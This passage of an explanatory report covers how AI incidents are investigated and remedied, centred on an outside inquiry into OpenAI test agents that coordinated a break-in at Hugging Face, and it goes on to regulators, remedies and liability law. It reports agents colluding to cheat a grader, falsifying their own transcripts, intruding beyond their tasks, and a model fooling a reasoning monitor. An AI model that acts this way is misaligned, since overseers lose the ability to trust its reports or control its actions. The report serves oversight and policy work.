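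A developer can also use evidence that outsiders usually can't reach. Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had first reported, using the models involved, one of which was unreleased. It also examined those models' internal activity and searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias, which is useful for prevention. Readers have to take most of this on trust, although Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it.

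### Six days at OpenAI

The best documented outside investigation examined the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal OpenAI test, not in public use. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried it out. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the investigation's methods and limits at unusual length.

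They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. In their first draft, they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days. They still found the data incomplete in their second draft, and OpenAI invited them back for two more. They published on 26 August.

The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the team couldn't use them to tell how many agents saw the plan and stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The team already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. The team realised only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organised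 much of it.

The agreement listed seven questions:

| Question | The investigators' answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To complete hacking exercises using only a specified weakness in each target |
| What happened, in what order? | Agents set up a shared message board on 8 July and turned to Hugging Face in force on 11 July |
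| How did the agents reason? | They recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but wanted to help the group find a way to cheat |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They tried to, but the reasoning the team saw was about fooling an automated grader, not people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the exercise itself contribute? | Yes, because an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break in the permitted way |

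OpenAI requested the last question. The question is fair, but its likely answer would also shift some of the blame from the model to the exercise.

The team was not allowed to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, and anything after 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued past that date. One researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why they took orders from one another so readily, but the team wasn't allowed to pursue it.

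The investigators also couldn't run the research model that made up most of the group. OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators therefore couldn't replay the incident with one element changed, the method that led Anthropic to abandon its first diagnosis. They had to work almost entirely from records and from conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### Checking the records

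The team tested how complete the records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the actions they could read covered a bit over 90%. A sample of 100 leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty, but the check takes little effort, and any investigator who receives data from a company could repeat it.

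In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, agents deliberately falsified entries about what they had done. They believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check.

The investigators found some falsified entries, all of them small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery is made to be hard to find. The conclusions about the attack as a whole are fairly safe because they rest on many agents' transcripts and a separate copy of the message board. Findings about what one agent did at one moment are less secure. Earlier sections described tamper-evident logs as a precaution, and this case suggests that investigators of agents will need them routinely.

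#### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million and a person could read 300 tokens a minute, reading all 1,300 would take about 217,000 hours, or more than a hundred working years. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made their account too charitable. It also made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than they could check. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

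The weakness isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's own incidents. They would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Using an analyst from another developer would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, and an open-weight model could run inside the company's systems, so transcripts wouldn't have to leave them. But research on correlated errors suggests that a different model may still make many of the same mistakes. People also need to read a random sample of the material themselves, not only the passages the AI analyst selects.

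### Was it independent?

Critics argue that this investigation was not independent by the standards of other industries, and that OpenAI gained credit for outside scrutiny while undergoing little of it. OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed the questions, set the dates and supplied the evidence. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. It could also decline to invite the investigators back, which gave them a reason not to be too harsh.

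Wijk and colleagues concede part of the last point. They write in a footnote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions. Few investigators admit to such pressure, and the admission makes the report more credible, but it is also direct evidence that the problem the critics describe is real.

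The redactions seem to have done limited damage. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, and the team published the terms of the arrangement with the results.

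The best argument for the investigation is that its findings change the remedy. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked, because many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate answer. Taking out the impossible tasks might therefore have removed much of the motive, which hiding the answers better would not have done.

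"Outside investigation" is probably more accurate than "independent investigation". Such an investigation resembles the inquiry Cruise commissioned into its 2023 crash, except that Cruise paid its investigators.

### What METR asks for

METR published a proposal for how incidents should be investigated on 28 July, the day before it agreed the narrower terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that companies would log all incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and outsiders would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 such incidents across the major developers in a report that May.

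A full investigation would first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether they deceived people or would have gone further. It would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, with a shorter first inquiry to establish basic facts for the public.

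| What METR asks for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
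| For the deepest inquiries, models retrained without the suspected data | None, for the same reason |

The methods in the bottom two rows are expensive, but only they could trace an incident back to training. A developer may reasonably refuse to retrain a frontier model for every incident. Searching the training data is much cheaper, and OpenAI did something similar on its own initiative to explain the goblins in ChatGPT's output.

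METR's next investigation has broader terms. It covers all four of Anthropic's incidents, which took place in tests. According to Anthropic, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement, announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended, so the first term has probably ended. A list of METR's updates up to 5 November includes no findings from the investigation, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the list also omits the published Hugging Face report.

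#### Outsiders with an employee's access

Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies before an incident occurs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also listed criteria for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

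Giving evaluators better access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more, as two of METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show. Both assessed general risks rather than particular incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The evaluators saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers of the second review therefore get better-informed conclusions that are harder to check.

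Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks this is the wrong direction. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to rely on evaluators' private judgement. Auditors in other fields check claims using settled methods, which don't yet exist here. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other researchers can't develop those methods or point out mistakes.

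The same applies to incidents, because an investigator's conclusion about why a model attacked someone is a scientific claim. Anthropic's first diagnosis failed within weeks when its own researchers tested it.

### What regulators can compel

A regulator can investigate a company without its consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that covers documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law.

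These powers would avoid some of the limits that Wijk and colleagues accepted. An FTC lawyer could question engineers under oath about training or safeguards, and OpenAI could not choose the dates. But the FTC mainly enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so its lawyers look for evidence of a violation. They might establish that a company exaggerated its safety testing without finding out why the model misbehaved. The FTC also keeps much of what it collects confidential, and a settlement can end a case before any technical findings become public.

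The EU's AI Office has powers better suited to the technical work. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Developers that refuse or supply misleading information risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

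With that access, investigators could run the replays that the team at OpenAI couldn't. But neither article provides for sworn testimony, and the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, so it could dispute whether the office may examine that model. This year the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which are the mildest of these powers.

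Like NHTSA, a regulator that investigates AI incidents would also sometimes have to judge its own rules and past decisions.

### A board for AI incidents

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, suggested creating an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, as part of a wider plan for collecting compulsory, voluntary and public incident reports. GovAI has also recommended independent investigations for serious cases. California's and New York's laws only require developers to file short reports.

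In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). For the Hugging Face incident, many of those facts were available only because OpenAI had agreed to give three outsiders access.

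#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were government officials and security experts from private companies, who kept their other jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas.

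Its best-known report, from 2024, covered an intrusion in summer 2023 in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. The board found that Microsoft no longer had evidence for that explanation but had not publicly corrected it. Microsoft corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

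Microsoft cooperated, so the board did not need subpoenas in that case. The board's part-time membership was a weakness, because members from technology companies could end up reviewing a competitor or a customer. Its legal basis was also weak. The administration asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena powers, but Congress did not. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered several federal agencies, but it reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead.

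In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board never finished the investigation. An administration could end an AI board created by executive order just as easily, perhaps during an investigation that embarrassed the government or one of its suppliers.

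#### What a law would have to settle

| Choice | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | A workable version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents that the law defines | Significant incidents, chosen case by case | Deaths and serious injuries, agents entering outside systems without permission, and other cases the board selects |
| Staff | About 400 employees, helped by outside parties | Part-time officials and industry experts | A small permanent staff, helped by developers' engineers under its direction |
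| Subpoenas | Yes | No | Yes, covering logs, staff and the ability to run the model |
| Evidence | Operators must preserve it, and courts may not use the board's report in damages suits | No statute of its own | An immediate duty to preserve the transcripts and the exact model, with the same limit on using the report |

Preserving models for investigation deserves more attention than it usually gets. OpenAI cut off its own researchers' access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it also puts evidence out of investigators' reach. A law could let a company isolate a dangerous model while requiring it to keep a working copy that the board's staff can run in a sealed environment.

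Investigations, like reporting duties, should not require that someone was injured, or a board could not examine cases like the Hugging Face break-in. The board would also need to be able to decline cases, so that it doesn't spend its time on routine failures that a company can fix itself.

### Would it work?

#### Too few experts

A board wouldn't need many people, which helps answer the usual objection that hardly anyone outside the large developers can do this work and that those companies pay far more than a government agency. If a thorough inquiry took five investigators six months, ten inquiries a year would require about 25. Money for this kind of work also exists. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 for all its projects, including incident investigations.

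The board could borrow the rest from developers, as the NTSB does through its party system. In embedded evaluation, by contrast, outsiders work inside the company on terms the company sets. Borrowed engineers could still steer an inquiry, as Boeing tried to do in public, so the board would need enough staff of its own to notice.

#### Trade secrets

Developers have a stronger case here, because an investigation into training causes has to examine how a company trains its models, and those details can be very valuable to rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

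The difficulty is who decides what to redact. In the two METR cases with substantial redactions, the company under examination did. US law generally bars the NTSB from publishing trade secrets, but allows it to do so where public health and safety require it, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. Under the same rule, an AI board could withhold how a reward signal was built but publish the fact that it had favoured cheating. Some disputes would be hard, because the fact that a model learned a behaviour from a particular kind of exercise can be both the trade secret and the safety lesson.

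#### Security

The board would be an attractive target because an investigation file on a hacking agent contains working attack methods, and perhaps access to a model capable of repeating them. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The team at OpenAI avoided much of this risk by working on the company's premises, and a board could do the same for the most dangerous material. The board would keep its own copy of a cryptographic fingerprint of that material to detect later changes. It can also describe the cause of an incident without giving instructions for an attack. For example, it could report that the developer gave thousands of agents impossible tasks and left them running for days, but leave out how an agent escaped.

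#### Causes too uncertain to name

The most fundamental objection is that nobody may be able to find the probable cause of a model's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code meant to monitor it. The transcript might look almost the same whether the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, or meant to escape monitoring. If it was confused, a filter that blocks such actions until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs much stronger measures.

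Investigators have made limited progress on questions like this. Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, even though they had the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, even with access to everything it had kept. A board required to name one cause in every case could choose whichever sounded most convincing.

A board can identify some causes precisely and report that others remain unresolved. In the Microsoft case, neither the company nor the review board established how the hackers obtained the key. The board could still show which ordinary precautions Microsoft had neglected and recommend them to other cloud companies. For the Hugging Face incident, an AI board could probably have named the impossible tasks and the agents' ability to communicate as contributing causes, listed the training question as unresolved, and described the experiment that would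 settle it.

Such a result would be less satisfying than the NTSB's usual one-sentence finding, but it would be easier to correct, as long as the board published how sure it was of each part and reopened the case when someone ran the missing experiment.

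## Repair, withdrawal and liability

A developer usually has to act before anyone has established the full cause of a failure. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave the early account of its options in *Deployment corrections*, listing five: block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, and shut the model down. They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that gives out instructions for making a biological weapon. Most documented repairs since then have dealt with smaller faults. Two common ones, changing the system prompt and rolling back to an earlier version, are not separate items on the 2023 list.

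### Six remedies

| Remedy | Typical speed | Cause or symptom? | What it may break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The cause, if the prompt was at fault; otherwise the symptom | Answers to unrelated questions | Rerun the failing conversations and ordinary tasks with both prompts |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | The symptom | Harmless requests that it blocks by mistake | Try new wordings of dangerous and harmless requests |
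| Roll back | About a day | The fault goes, but its cause may stay unknown | Products adjusted to the newer version | Run both versions on the same prompts |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Possibly the cause | Any product that relied on the old model's habits | Compare old and new models on fresh cases |
| Restrict access | Minutes to days | Neither, but fewer people meet the fault | Products of the customers who lose access | Try to get around the restriction |
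| Withdraw the model | Hours, once decided | Neither, but a hosted model stops doing harm | Every product that depends on it | Look for the model on every host, including other companies' clouds |

A new system prompt affects only the product it belongs to. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's prompt, the heater company's assistant, which has its own prompt, stays the same. Changing the prompt also removes the cause of a defect only when the prompt was the cause, as with the word limit in Claude Code. When OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, the habit remained in the model's weights.

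In the heater example, deleting the technician instruction would cut dangerous advice from 2% of runs to 0.5%. The company could then add a filter that catches 95% of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 conversations a day, 50 would produce dangerous advice before filtering. The filter would block all but two or three of those answers, but it would also block about 100 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the answers it blocked would be harmless.

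To check the filter, the company needs conversations that nobody used to design it, such as ones in which customers ask about "taking the cover off". If *n* independent runs produce no dangerous answer, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The company would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous.

A rollback is often the best choice when nobody knows the cause, because it reverses every recent change at once. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. But a rollback can remove security fixes, and it doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as saving false notes to an agent's memory.

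Retraining can remove a fault from the weights, but often only partly. In a laboratory test, Goodfire's most effective retraining run still left harmful answers at about 16% of their original rate. Checking a retrained model is also harder than checking a new filter, because the model may detect the test.

Restricting access can protect people while the developer works on a repair. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the cap several months later. Restrictions also need to be checked. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that has stronger protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of these protections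 don't work as intended.

Withdrawing a model used to be easier. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies would hesitate once a shutdown could break their customers' applications and possibly lead to deaths in some industries. They recommend writing contracts that let the developer restrict or shut down a model, and preparing fallback systems. They also list destroying the model as a shutdown option, which would leave investigators unable to rerun it.

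A workaround can hide a second fault, as one did with Anthropic's compiler bug. Developers should record which fault each workaround covers and keep the incident open until they have tested the system without the workaround.

### Compared with a vehicle recall

About a third of recalled vehicles are never repaired. A developer can replace a hosted model for every chatbot user at once, without notifying them or waiting for them to act. But API customers who chose a fixed snapshot keep the faulty version until they switch or the developer shuts it down, so they need a warning, as car owners do.

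US carmakers must notify the regulator and owners of a defect even when they can fix it remotely. AI developers have no general duty like this, and their users often never learn that a model has changed. Users need to know because replacing a model corrects only its future answers. A customer who followed bad advice last week may still have a heater with its casing open.

Nobody can retrieve released weights, but the developer can publish a corrected version and take down the old one. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

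### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply with a request risks the same fines as for withholding information.

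The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during this dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

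For AI systems, the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back from its users or disabling it. Shutting down a hosted model does both. With an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer stop distributing it, but a recall order would not retrieve or disable copies already downloaded. Article 93 also has no equivalent of the letter to owners or the free repair in a car recall.

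The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. The steps reported so far against OpenAI and Anthropic are requests for information, and neither company has had to withdraw a model as a result.

### The EU's new product liability rules

None of these remedies compensates someone who has already been harmed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. Someone who lost only money by following bad tax advice would need a different legal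 basis for a claim.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a company's servers. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Updates will probably also cause disputes about the new rules' start date. A company might argue that a chatbot launched in 2025 remains under the old rules, while a claimant argues that a later model made it a new product.

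#### A claim over the heater

Suppose the heater company launches its assistant in the EU in January 2027. In March a customer follows its advice, opens the casing and gets a severe shock. The claim could go like this:

1. The customer decides whom to sue. The heater company made the assistant, and the developer made one of its components, the model. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, both companies are liable for the full amount and can argue later about who pays what share. If only the heater company's instruction was at fault, the developer is not liable.
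2. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot and hospital records. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, which could include logs, the system prompt and replay results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
3. The customer tries to prove a defect, meaning that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must presume a defect if a company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
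4. Once the customer has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect. A shock after advice to open a plugged-in heater fits well.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them.
6. The companies can rebut any presumption, for example with timestamps showing that the customer opened the casing before asking. The court can also reduce the compensation if the customer was careless.

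The legal meaning of "defect" differs from an investigator's. A single screenshot can't show that a fault has raised the failure rate. But a court could decide that people are entitled to expect a heater maker's assistant never to recommend this, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the usual rate was 0.5% or 2%.

A developer may have nothing to disclose if it deleted the key conversation after 30 days under its normal policy, and it isn't clear that a court would treat this as a refusal to disclose. The directive has no equivalent of the US rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, so a company's own root-cause analysis could become evidence against it.

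The companies' best defence may be that the customer is complaining about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The heater customer could answer that the assistant's software produced the advice, and that the defect is in the software. That seems the better argument, since the directive expressly covers AI systems, but the courts have yet to settle it.

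### American suits over chatbots

In a 2025 case over the chatbot app Character.AI, a US federal judge drew a similar distinction, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about ideas or expression within it (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). This allowed the design-defect claims to proceed without deciding whether the design had caused the harm.

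Many private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI on similar grounds. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of their cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market and designed it to be agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. They have to prove that the design produced the harmful answers and that those answers led to the harm.

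#### From the design to the answer

Most single answers can't be tied to specific programming, as developers argue, but replays can show how much a design choice contributed on average. In the heater example, the rate of dangerous answers was 2% with the technician instruction and 0.5% without it. Assuming the instruction never prevented a dangerous answer, 75% of the dangerous answers would not have occurred without it. This would be good evidence in American civil courts, which usually ask whether something is more likely than not. A rise from 0.5% to 0.8% would give only 37.5%, which is below half. The plaintiff's experts can run this test only if the old model, prompt and settings still exist and the court gives them access.

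#### From the answer to the harm

Investigators cannot replay a person's life to test whether a chatbot caused a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide.

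The 100 referrals are relevant, but counting them doesn't measure the effect of the harmful replies. The user's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they could also have made him more vulnerable to those replies. The plaintiffs' difficulty is that harmful messages before a death don't prove that the person would have lived without them.

The link is weaker still when the user harms someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

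Medical cases may be easier to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Because stopping such drugs is known to cause seizures, the court would mainly have to decide whether she followed the schedule and whether that led to her death.

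#### The states' cases

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The cases rest largely on consumer protection law, so the states may be able to win penalties and court orders without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states still argue that OpenAI caused foreseeable harm by making ChatGPT agreeable and humanlike to keep people using it.

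In its public reply, OpenAI discusses its safeguards and says it will keep improving them. It argues causation more fully in the private suits. Fortune notes that all the states' examples may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT, but the states say it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous. A court would therefore need tests of the current version to decide what OpenAI must change now, while compensation for an earlier injury depends on the version the person used.

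In June, the Florida Attorney General went further, adding to consumer protection claims a claim of strict liability for a design defect, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. The last argument is the least developed. The alternatives in that part of the complaint are a chatbot without the harmful features, more safety testing, and keeping the safety teams that OpenAI dissolved. Testing might have revealed a fault, but it isn't itself an alternative design. Florida's case would be stronger if the state could show that a particular change, such as removing a reward for agreeable answers, reduces harmful replies while keeping the chatbot useful.

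Courts have not yet adopted a general theory of when an AI product is defective or what its maker owes users, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

California's November suit concerns models under test, not public chatbots. It is based on the July attack on Hugging Face and seeks civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (the removal of a public danger). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors models before release.
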